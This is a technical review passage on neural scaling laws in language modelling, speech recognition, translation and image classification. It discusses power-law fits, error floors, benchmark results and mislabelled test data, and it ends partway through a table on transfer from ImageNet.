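Another explanation is that error falls more slowly in fields whose data contains more rare patterns. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and a network learns a pattern once it has seen it often enough. With a hundred times the data, the network learns ten times as many patterns. The patterns it hasn't learned then account for a tenth as large a share of cases as before, so the error also falls to a tenth, an exponent of 0.5. If frequency falls only as 1/k^1.1, there are many more rare patterns and the exponent is about 0.09. That is close to Hestness's figures for language, but the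 match is weak evidence because one can choose the frequencies to produce almost any exponent below 1.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for this second idea. Researchers have proved versions of it for simplified systems, such as networks that store associations. But others have found power-law curves in artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on a graph, so rare patterns can't be the only cause.

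Cagnetta and colleagues offer a theory for language that requires no fitting to learning curves. It has three steps:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, chance produces apparent links of size about P^(−1/2). A model can make use of a distant token only if the real link stands out from this noise, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)).
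- Each extra token of context makes the next token less uncertain, but by less and less. The uncertainty above its floor falls as n^(−γ).
- Putting the two together, the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For example, if β is 1, quadrupling the text doubles the usable context. In TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, γ is 0.325, so doubling the context removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

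To test the theory, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ in TinyStories and in a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained transformers from scratch on growing amounts of each. The predicted slopes agreed well with the measured ones. This is a much stronger test than choosing a frequency law to match a known curve, but both collections are tiny compared with the training data of a modern language model. The theory also assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks. Because the theory concerns text, it can't yet explain why speech recognition has an exponent of 0.3.

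In their review, Lavie and colleagues say a leading hypothesis is that the exponents reflect the structure of the data, but they warn against treating them as universal constants. An exponent can depend on how researchers prepare the data and on whether the network learns its own features during training.

### Carrying a curve from one dataset to another

If the exponent depends on the data, a developer who switches datasets may have to start again with a new series of runs. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a cheaper way. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, 528 in all. The datasets ranged from English web pages to mathematics and computer code. They then paired models that had the same size and the same number of training tokens but different data, and found that one loss predicts the other:

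L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the two datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the reducible losses on the two datasets fall with the same exponent.

For example, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10 when predicting loss on code from loss on a set of educational web pages. The floors are 1.97 for the web pages and 0.85 for code, so a loss of 2.97 on the web pages corresponds to 1.48 on code. If more training halves the reducible part of the loss on the web pages, bringing the loss down to 2.47, the loss on code falls to 1.14. The reducible part on code falls by 53%, slightly more than half.

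Across all pairs of datasets, κ lay between 0.88 and 1.13, so English and code had similar exponents even though their floors were far apart. The best model size also grew at nearly the same rate for all six datasets, in proportion to compute raised to a power of 0.50 to 0.52. This supports Henighan's finding of a common rule, but with the lower, corrected exponent. All six datasets consist of text, and the models shared one design and one training method, so the result doesn't show that speech and images have similar exponents.

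The relation held up well when the researchers tested it on models trained with 20 times the largest compute budget used in the fits. Such a forecast still needs one large run, because it uses the loss of a big model on the first dataset to predict the loss of an equally big model on the second. It also needs far fewer small runs. With only eight models trained on a new dataset, a translated scaling law had an R² of at least 0.986 over all 88 models, while a law fitted to the eight alone ranged from 0.45 to 0.975.

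Predictions for specific tests were less reliable. For large models trained on new data, the best method's predictions of loss were off by 1.2% on average for one set of questions about everyday situations, but by 10% for a set of easy science questions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what determines relations of this kind. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, they plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, and changed one factor at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes text very differently, hardly moved it.

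This result shows that two models with the same training data and the same training loss will also have similar losses on other text. It does not prove that data alone sets the scaling exponent, because one model may have needed ten times as much compute to reach that training loss, and a plot of loss against loss would not show the difference.

### Whether network design can change the exponent

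Most researchers still accept Hestness's finding about design. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the conventional wisdom is that changes to a network generally affect only the constants. Its example is Muon, a recent optimizer that can use compute 40% more efficiently than the usual one at both small and large scales. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a stronger version, still a hypothesis, in which networks fall into broad classes, each with fixed exponents, and the data, design and training settings change only the coefficients.

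*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites two exceptions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, these forces rotate with it, and building this symmetry into the network changed the exponents for model size, data and compute. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan found that a network's ability to learn its own features improved the exponents on hard problems but made little difference on easier ones. Perhaps the designs that Hestness and colleagues compared were too alike in what they assumed about their data for their exponents to differ.

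The choice of optimizer may also affect how fast error falls. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simplified model that learns only how to combine a fixed set of random features. On data with statistics resembling those of language, the scaling exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more elaborate method. Halving the loss would take a model about 320 times larger in the first case and 9 times larger in the second. Ramani and Jain leave open whether these results hold for large language models, where recent evidence suggests that the more elaborate method's advantage may shrink with scale.

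Whether error falls at the same rate for different designs affects how developers choose between them. Hestness and colleagues suggested testing new designs on small datasets, since designs with parallel curves keep the same ranking as the data grows. If the slopes differ, the ranking can reverse. *Coupled Scaling* cites a comparison of language models by Tay and colleagues in which the curves depended on the design and the rankings changed, so the best design in a small test may not be the best for a large run.

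## Speech recognition and translation

In Hestness's comparison, error fell faster with more data in speech recognition than in translation. Each network learned one task in one language or language pair. Developers now train single models on many languages, and the average can improve while some languages make no progress, so a useful forecast has to cover each language separately.

### Larger speech models

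Li and colleagues describe Deep Speech 2, a 2016 Baidu system, as an early case of a power law in word error rate. Baidu's researchers trained it on increasingly large portions of about 12,000 hours of English speech. A tenfold increase in audio cut the word error rate by roughly 40%, and the rate was still falling when they had used all the recordings.

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) extended the range of training data to 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. English error fell quickly up to about 13,000 hours, more slowly up to 54,000, and by only about one more percentage point over the last twelvefold increase. Other languages gained more from that increase, since most of them started with far less audio. OpenAI did not publish the recordings, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

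In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on public recordings, training 13 models that both transcribe and translate speech. Seven ranged from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters and learned from the same 180,000 hours of audio in 150 languages. Five more had 1 billion parameters and learned from other amounts, between 11,250 and 360,000 hours. The last had 18 billion parameters and learned from 360,000 hours. The researchers knew of no larger speech model at the time.

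They then fitted a power law to the word error rate itself instead of the loss:

WER(x) = β·x^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the training compute, and α is negative, so error falls as x grows. They fitted the law separately for each of the 102 languages in FLEURS, a multilingual speech test. The fits for model size typically had an R² of about 0.95.

Because the formula has no error floor, a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Chen and colleagues report how well their curves fit, but they don't report a forecast for any model left out of the fit. As a rough check, the table below shows the result of fitting the formula to their published error rates for the five smallest models, up to 4 billion parameters, and using it to predict the error of the 18-billion-parameter model.

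| Language | Hours of speech in training | Error at 0.25 billion | Error at 4 billion | Predicted at 18 billion | Measured at 18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73,000 | 16.8% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Russian | 20,000 | 36.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 27.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Georgian | 90 | 130.9% | 74.2% | 55.7% | 45.1% |
| Amharic | 75 | 174.9% | 93.7% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
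| Marathi | 23 | 52.0% | 26.7% | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| Swahili | 13 | 50.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| Afrikaans | 5.5 | 86.6% | 92.3% | 119% | 92.3% |

For Spanish, the law predicts half the large model's actual error. The forecasts for Georgian and Amharic are closer in relative terms, perhaps because error rates in those languages are still far above any minimum. These results cover only a few languages and one fitting method, but they show that an R² of 0.95 does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

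The shortfall may be due to a floor, or the largest models might have done better with other settings. Chen and colleagues deliberately used identical training settings at every size, which keeps the comparison simple but can distort the fitted law, as Li and colleagues' refits showed. A floor can't explain why the 18-billion-parameter model did worse than the 9-billion one in some languages, such as Danish, where error rose from 63.3% to 69.8%. In Irish, error fell from 77.4% to 33.3% after improving slowly at every smaller size. No power law would predict such a large drop, which may reflect a mistake in the table.

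Larger models helped most where training audio was scarce. Increasing model size from 1 to 9 billion parameters cut the average error on the 50 languages with the least audio, each with under 35 hours, from 59% to 45%. English error on FLEURS fell from 9.7% to 8.5% over the same step, a smaller drop in both absolute and relative terms. The 50 languages are still far behind English, with almost one error for every two words.

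Chen and colleagues also predicted the average error on English, Spanish and Turkish from training compute, using models saved partway through training. For a fixed model size, R² was about 0.82. They suggest that developers can use early results to estimate a run's final error, which would help them stop bad runs early. But results from partway through training misled Kaplan's group.

### More hours, or different hours

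At a fixed size of 1 billion parameters, more audio reduced errors in most languages, but much less regularly than a larger model did. Across languages, hours of training speech explained only about half the variation in error (R² of about 0.5). One reason is that some languages are spelled more as they sound than others. Spanish, which is spelled much as it sounds, reached a word error rate of 9.0% at the largest model size with 2,000 hours of audio, while English needed 73,000 hours to reach 7.7%. French had more audio than Spanish, but its error rate was still 13.2%.

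Performance in some languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, hardly improved as the total training audio grew from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, but it improved a lot when Chen and colleagues added another 180,000 hours from YouTube. They conclude that more audio of the same kind soon stops helping, and that further gains depend on new kinds of recordings.

The YouTube recordings also increased the amount of audio, and much more for some languages than others. Korean went from about 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000, but Dutch only from 1,700 to 2,900. Still, the Korean results support the researchers' view. Almost all the original Korean audio (970 hours) came from one collection of conversations. On a test drawn from that collection, adding the YouTube recordings barely changed the 18-billion-parameter model's error, from 15.2% to 15.0%. If only quantity mattered, a twelvefold increase should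 have noticeably reduced the error on this test too.

Adding data sometimes made results worse. Cantonese error rose, for example, probably because the much larger amount of Mandarin interfered. The 1-billion-parameter model may have been too small to learn everything in the larger training sets. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less audio repeated it more often. A curve from these runs therefore reflects repetition as well as hours of audio, and is not quite the learning curve that Hestness and colleagues measured with the best network for each dataset.

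### Where speech errors stop falling

A word error rate depends on the reference transcript as well as on the system. If 2% of the words in the reference are wrong, a perfect system will still score about 2%. Disagreement between careful transcribers has the same effect. One may write "gonna" where another writes "going to", or they may hear a muffled name differently. If they disagree on 4% of words, a system that always matches the first transcriber will score about 4% against the second, however much compute its developers add. The Open ASR Leaderboard removes capitals and fillers before counting errors, which eliminates some of these disagreements but not those over muffled names.

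Random mistakes in the training transcripts slow learning but don't necessarily limit it, because the right word is still the most common label for its sound and a network can learn it from enough examples. If the mistakes are systematic, say because captioners always leave out repeated words, the network learns to leave those words out too, and more captions of the same kind won't correct it. Chen and colleagues used a cleaned 180,000-hour subset of a 500,000-hour YouTube collection with very noisy transcripts.

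Some transcription errors have little to do with sound. Japanese can write *hashi*, "bridge", in any of three scripts, and a system that picks a different one from the transcriber is marked wrong. To separate these errors from errors of sound, Chen and colleagues converted both the output and the reference into one script and recounted the errors. On Japanese and on the Mandarin of Taiwan, the error rate after conversion soon levelled off as models grew, while the ordinary error rate kept falling. For Taiwan's Mandarin, the share of wrong characters fell from 50.2% with the smallest model to 18.7% with the largest. So the small models could already match sounds well, and most of the later gain was in writing. A single power law fitted to the total error hides this difference, because one part is nearly flat while the other is still falling steeply.

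On easier tests, the largest models have little left to gain from size. The OWLS models with 9 and 18 billion parameters had error rates of 1.9% and 2.0% on clean English audiobook recordings, and Whisper Large v3 also had 2.0%. Canary, which was trained on only four European languages, had 1.5%. Doubling the training audio for the 18-billion-parameter model left its error rate at 2.0% in English and 4.8% on a Mandarin reading test. Systems still differ on more varied speech, such as that in the Open ASR Leaderboard, where Whisper trails the leader by two percentage points.

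### Translating speech

The same OWLS models also translate speech into written text in another language, and they gained more from size on this task. For English to German, BLEU rose from 16.6 at 1 billion parameters to 28.9 at 9 billion. The smallest model scored below 5, which the researchers count as unintelligible, on 9 of 15 translations from English, while the 9-billion-parameter model scored above 15 on 12 of the 15.

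Chen and colleagues also fitted a power law to BLEU, this one rising. The fit must eventually fail because BLEU cannot exceed 100. If the English–German gain continued at the same rate, a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters would score 100, which requires reproducing the reference translation word for word.

The amount of training data again predicted scores poorly across language pairs, with an R² of about 0.55. English-to-German scores even fell as the 1-billion-parameter model received more data, and the researchers suspect that it ran out of capacity. Japanese-to-English translation was the clearest case where larger models did not score significantly higher. The training data included only one hour of that task, but nearly 19,000 hours of Japanese transcription.

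### Two halves of a translation network

Before general language models took over, most translation systems had two parts. An encoder reads the source sentence and converts it into numbers. A decoder then writes the translation piece by piece, using those numbers and what it has already written. Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) found that counting all the parameters together did not predict loss well, so they gave each part its own exponent:

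L = floor + a·Nₑ^(−p)·N_d^(−q)

Nₑ and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2 and q is 0.3. Doubling the encoder alone removes 13% of the reducible loss, doubling the decoder alone removes 19%, and doubling both removes 29%. For a fixed total number of parameters, the loss is lowest when the encoder has a fraction p/(p + q) of them, which is 40% here. A network with 90% of its parameters in the encoder would have about 46% more reducible loss than the best network of the same total size.

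A plausible reason the exponents differ is that the decoder has to produce fluent text in the target language, which is much the same task as language modelling, while the encoder only has to represent an existing sentence. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting parameters equally between the encoder and decoder in every OWLS model, so their law in total size assumes that split.

Gordon and colleagues (2021) fitted a power law relating translation loss to data and parameters. They wanted to estimate what a developer would gain by paying for more translated sentences in a language that has few. Using a learning curve this way is sensible if the new sentences resemble the old ones. OWLS suggests that this condition is important, at least in speech.

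The scaling curve for translation also depends on which side of each test pair is the original text. Ghorbani and colleagues found that loss kept falling well as models grew when the target side was original, but fell less when it was a translation. This may be because translated text is plainer and stays closer to the wording of the source, so a modest decoder already predicts much of it. A developer could therefore measure two different slopes for the same series of models by changing whether the target text is original or translated.

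The annual WMT contest uses source texts originally written in the source language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that source text that is itself a translation can make the evaluation less accurate. Using original source text is also closer to real use, but it means that the reference in the target language is translated text, on which bigger models show smaller gains in loss. Human ratings of the output avoid this problem.

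### General models against translation systems

In the 2025 contest, people rated translations for 16 language pairs, most of them on the 0-to-100 scale. The table compares the best general language model, the best model that its developers had trained further for translation, and ONLINE-B, an anonymised public translation service. A dash means that people did not rate ONLINE-B for that pair.

| From English to | Best general model | Best model tuned for translation | ONLINE-B | Professional translators |
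|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 | 88.4 | – | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | – | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | – | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | – | 9.6 |

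Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each language had different annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general model in every row except Chinese, where Claude 4 led, and Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 led. Across all 16 language pairs, Gemini finished in the top group 14 times. The professional translations were in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs where Kocmi and colleagues count them as available.

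Most of the tuned systems are themselves general models, so these results don't show general models beating an older technology. All but one of the outside teams used a language model, and many took an open one and trained it on translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best tuned system in several rows, has only 7 billion parameters. It beat DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, by 80.2 to 73.6 when translating into Russian and by 87.1 to 85.1 into Czech. Targeted training can evidently make up for a large difference in size in a well-resourced language, but the same model finished 14 points behind Gemini when translating into Icelandic.

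NLLB, an encoder-decoder system with 3.3 billion parameters, is an example of the older approach. It scored 24.1 for translation into Icelandic and 53.5 for Serbian, far below the leading systems, but 75.6 for Bhojpuri.

The ratings are too noisy to be as precise as their decimal places imply. On passages that every annotator scored, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.85 for Bhojpuri but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Gemini also had an advantage unrelated to training, because it generated extra text to work through the problem before answering. It produced 16.4 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million. Kocmi and colleagues could not say how much this helped.

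Evidence from the 2026 contest so far comes mainly from automatic judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares the team's translation models with many rivals on 20 of the contest's language pairs. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-Sol got 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 got 89.2, Tencent's largest model, which did not use thinking, got 85.6, and Microsoft's translation service got 66.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. Without thinking it got 83.7, so the same trained model gained nearly nine points from extra computation at the time of use, though it may have favoured its own output in both cases.

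Automatic scores may not match human judgments of translation quality. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but ranked lower when people rated the translations, perhaps because its developers had used similar scores in training. Another automatic judge, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), ranks models in broadly the same order as Tencent's, with strong general-purpose models near the top and small open ones near the bottom. This agreement only modestly supports the order, because both methods use language models to judge language models.

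Scores from successive years don't form a single learning curve, because the organisers keep making the test harder. A flat or falling score would therefore be weak evidence about whether translation had improved. For 2025, the organisers used a model to estimate each text's difficulty and kept the hardest news, speech and social media posts. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an older test based on the 2024 contest as mostly "solved" and the 2026 one as much harder.

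Speech was the hardest kind of material to translate in the 2025 contest. The best score into Estonian was 71.0 for speech, compared with 96.8 for literary text. Most systems worked from Whisper transcripts, and the organisers think transcription errors were the likely cause of the difficulty. Better speech recognition would probably have raised the speech scores even without any improvement in translation itself.

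### A language with little data

Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, is the hardest case in the table. No system reached 10 points out of 100, and the professional translators' reference scored only 9.6. A human score this low may mean that the translations, the ratings or both are faulty, and the annotators' scores correlated at only 0.17. The systems also often write Swahili instead of Maasai, an error that is easy to recognise. Many Maasai people also speak Swahili, but it belongs to a different language family.

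Data from another language can make translations worse. In Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write the formal standard language instead of the dialect, and half of the 18 systems that people rated scored below 4, including Algharb, the top system into Chinese. Extra training for translation lowered the score of Command A, a general model from Cohere, from 74.0 to 34.6.

Results were much better for Bhojpuri, where Gemini scored 94.9. Bhojpuri shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, a related language with far more text, and this may have helped. But the contest didn't test that explanation, and nobody outside Google knows how much Bhojpuri was in Gemini's training data.

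OWLS gives a slightly better view because it lists the hours for each language. Galician and Finnish had almost the same amount of transcribed speech, 39 and 38.5 hours, but the largest model made errors on 20.1% of Galician words and 42.1% of Finnish ones. The training set has plenty of audio in close relatives of Galician, including Spanish and Portuguese, while the only close relative of Finnish in the set is Estonian, with 42 hours. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Finnish words are long and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error.

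Afrikaans shows that ample training data in a closely related language doesn't guarantee low error. Dutch, which is close to Afrikaans, had 1,700 hours of data, yet the error for Afrikaans was 86.6% with the smallest model and 92.3% with the largest, and higher at sizes in between. The models may have written Dutch instead. A forecast for Afrikaans based on the usual curve would have been badly wrong.

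Chen and colleagues tested models of different sizes on Quechua, an Indigenous language of Peru that was absent from the training set. Without examples, increasing model size did not help. The model with 0.25 billion parameters got 36.9% of characters wrong, and the one with 18 billion got 41.3% wrong. The researchers then gave each model a few recordings with transcripts along with the one to transcribe, without any further training. With three such examples, the error fell to 28.1% for the largest model but only to 34.5% for the smallest. The larger models had evidently learned something from other languages that applied to Quechua, but they needed a few Quechua examples to use it.

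Tencent's models come closest to a direct test of whether size can replace data in translation. Hy-MT2, the previous version, officially covered 38 languages, and its successor covers 102. On 64 languages with fewer resources, translating to and from Chinese, the two versions scored as follows on *Hy-MT3*'s automatic test:

| Model size | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 24.4 | 73.5 |
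| 7 billion | 37.8 | 88.4 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 63.9 | 91.5 |

Size helped a lot even in languages the older version did not officially support, so the larger Hy-MT2 models must have carried over something from other languages or from text in their original training. But the smallest new model beat the largest old one. Language coverage can't explain the whole difference, because the new version also had other improvements. It does seem to explain most of it, since on the 33 better-resourced languages the largest model's score for translation to and from Chinese rose only from 90.4 to 94.1.

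Even this test leaves out some of the hardest languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi among the contest's new languages, but Tencent's team excluded all three from its results.

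## Image recognition

Hestness and colleagues found their power law for images by training on subsets of ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.2 million pictures. Most researchers used nothing larger, so nobody knew whether hundreds of times more pictures would keep reducing error.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. Software assigned the labels using web pages and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a convolutional network on these pictures, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on the smaller dataset for each task.

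Pretraining on JFT raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. This cut errors by less than 8% with 250 times as many images, whereas Hestness's exponent would imply a cut of about 80%. But the additional images had noisier labels and mostly different categories, so using them was not equivalent to training on a larger ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. They tested the resulting models on object detection (finding and naming each object in a scene) and segmentation (labelling every pixel). Scores rose logarithmically, by about the same number of points each time the data grew by the same factor. Mahajan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Instagram pictures a year later, according to the survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

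Larger networks gained more from the extra data. Training on JFT instead of ImageNet raised the detection score by 3 points for a network with 152 layers but by only 1.87 for one with 50. An earlier study had found that performance plateaued at 100 million images, perhaps because it used smaller networks. Sun and colleagues thought their results also understated the value of data. One training run took two months on 50 graphics processors, so they could not search for better settings and chose them based on experience with a million images.

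### A logarithm or a power law

A logarithmic rise can't continue forever, because the score can't exceed 100%. Over a limited range, though, it looks much like a power-law fall in error. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network with 303 million parameters had a lowest error of 27.8% with 30 million training pictures and 20.5% with 300 million. The table extends a logarithmic curve and a plain power law through those two results to show how similar the two can be.

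| Training pictures | Logarithmic curve | Power law | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| 100 million | 24.0% | 23.7% | – |
| 300 million | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 1 billion | 16.7% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| 3 billion | 13.2% | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| 300 billion | Below zero | 8.2% | – |

At 100 million images, the two curves differ by only 0.3 points, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. Sun's four datasets covered a thirtyfold range in size, too little to distinguish the curves' shapes reliably.

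Beyond 300 million pictures, both curves predict fewer errors than were measured. A power law with a floor of 17.7% passes through the results at 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion pictures, and gives 19.1% at 1 billion, close to the measured 19.0%. That is only one check, because the other three results set the formula's three constants. The floor also applies only to this network and training time, since larger networks made fewer errors and the runs with the most data were still improving when they ended.

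### Levelling at both ends

The network in that example is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that vision transformers matched convolutional networks using a quarter to half of the compute. Their accuracy showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

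Zhai and colleagues extended that range. Their models had from 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters and learned from 1 million to 3 billion pictures, and the largest runs used over 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The main measure was ten-shot error. The researchers froze the trained network, fitted a simple classifier to its output using ten labelled pictures from each ImageNet category, and counted the mistakes. They took the best result at each compute budget and fitted this formula:

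E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

C is compute, and E is the error. In the middle of the range, error followed an ordinary power law over more than a hundredfold increase in compute. At the highest compute, it levelled off towards the floor, c. It also levelled off at the lowest compute, where the models did little better than guessing, and the constant d accounts for this. If d is 1 and b is 0.5, raising C from 0.1 to 1 removes only 26% of the reducible error, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 removes 68%.

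Results followed this curve only if model size and data grew along with compute. A network with 5.5 million parameters reached 51.6% accuracy with 30 million pictures and 52.1% with a hundred times as many. The network with 303 million parameters had too little data when it trained on only 30 million pictures. Its accuracy peaked at 72.2% after about 55 passes through them and fell to 67.2% after about 550.

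*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) puts the data exponent for ten-shot ImageNet error at about 0.65, roughly twice Hestness's figure for top-1 error, though the networks, images and error measures all differ. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues trained a model more than ten times larger than Zhai's and found that performance on other tasks still increased with scale.

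### Learning from captions

Image-text models learn from pictures with captions instead of category labels. The best-known design, OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for pictures and another for text, and training makes their outputs similar when a picture and caption match. To classify a picture, the model compares it with a short description of each category and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test.

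In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models of this kind on LAION, a public collection of up to 2 billion captioned pictures. They compared their models with OpenAI's, which had the same design but were trained on 400 million private picture-caption pairs. They fitted a power law relating error to compute for each of the two sets of models. The retrieval tests measure how often the right picture for a caption is among the model's first five choices.

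| Test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, OpenAI data | Fall in error with 10× compute, LAION | Same, OpenAI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Altered or harder versions of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 | 35% | 21% |

OpenAI's models improved faster at classification, while the LAION models improved faster at retrieval. A difference in training efficiency alone would probably have favoured the same group on every test. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the difference. The two groups also used different batch sizes (the number of examples processed in each training step), but varying the batch size changed results by only 0.2–0.5%. However, the OpenAI curves are based on only three models, and outsiders can't examine OpenAI's private training data.

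More data didn't always help in these experiments either. Two smaller models gained nothing, or got worse, when the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, unless they also trained for longer. A larger model gained almost nothing from longer training on 400 million pairs but improved clearly with 2 billion.

### Wrong labels

In a 2017 blog post, Sarah Constantin withdrew her earlier claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down, because accuracy on ImageNet would flatten as it neared 100% even if classifiers kept improving at a steady rate. If the error rate halves repeatedly, for example, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, so each gain is half the last. Constantin instead plotted the negative logarithm of the error, which rises by the same amount with each halving, and progress on ImageNet looked like a straight line. She plotted this against time,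 so the chart can't show how much of the progress came from compute.

Her correction works only while classifiers' own mistakes cause most of the measured error. Mislabeled test images can set a minimum error rate, as wrong transcripts do in speech recognition, and progress near that minimum looks slower even on a logarithmic scale.

ImageNet has many wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in its standard test and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder. A third of the pictures contain objects from more than one category, although the original test accepts only one answer. Another 3.8% contain nothing from any ImageNet category. The new labels aren't perfect, since the seven annotators were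 not experts on every category and could see suggestions from AI models.

The corrections raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, partly because the new test accepts any valid category. EVA-02, a specialised classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gained almost nothing, going from 91.33% to 91.38%, apparently because it repeats many of the errors in the original labels. By Volkov's figures, 4,150 of the 48,114 pictures that contain a valid category have a wrong original label, so a classifier that was always right could score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02 scored almost the same despite getting about 3% of the correctly labelled pictures wrong, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the mislabelled pictures.

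It probably learned these answers from similar mistakes in the training set, much as a speech system learns captioners' habits. A gain near 90% may therefore partly reflect better imitation of ImageNet's labellers. Zhai's results show a similar effect with ReaL, an earlier set of corrected labels. Zhai's largest model scored 90.45% on the original labels and its predecessor scored 88.55%, but on ReaL they scored 90.81% and 90.72%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced ReaL, had already found that the link between gains on the two sets of labels had weakened but was still significant.

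Scores on ReaL had nearly reached their maximum, though image recognition could still improve. BiT-L, an older convolutional network, was within 0.3 points of Zhai's largest model on ReaL. On ObjectNet, a harder collection of object photographs, BiT-L scored 58.7% and Zhai's model scored 70.5%.

### The value of an ImageNet gain

Researchers tuned their models on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years, so higher scores might have reflected those particular pictures rather than better recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test. They followed the original procedure closely, taking 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

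new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For each percentage point of accuracy that models gained on the old test, they gained about 1.11 points on the new one. Models that had merely adapted to the old pictures would have gained less on the new ones, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new pictures being slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures for the new test, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

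Although the slope is above 1, error fell by a smaller proportion on the new test than on the old one. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% on the old test removes 20% of the errors. By the formula, accuracy on the new test then rises from 63.1% to 68.6%, which removes 15%. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the new test's 10,000 labels are wrong.

Gains on ImageNet may not carry over to pictures from other sources. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks. The table gives the slope for models above 70% ImageNet accuracy, converted to a gain on a 100-point scale.

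| Task | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
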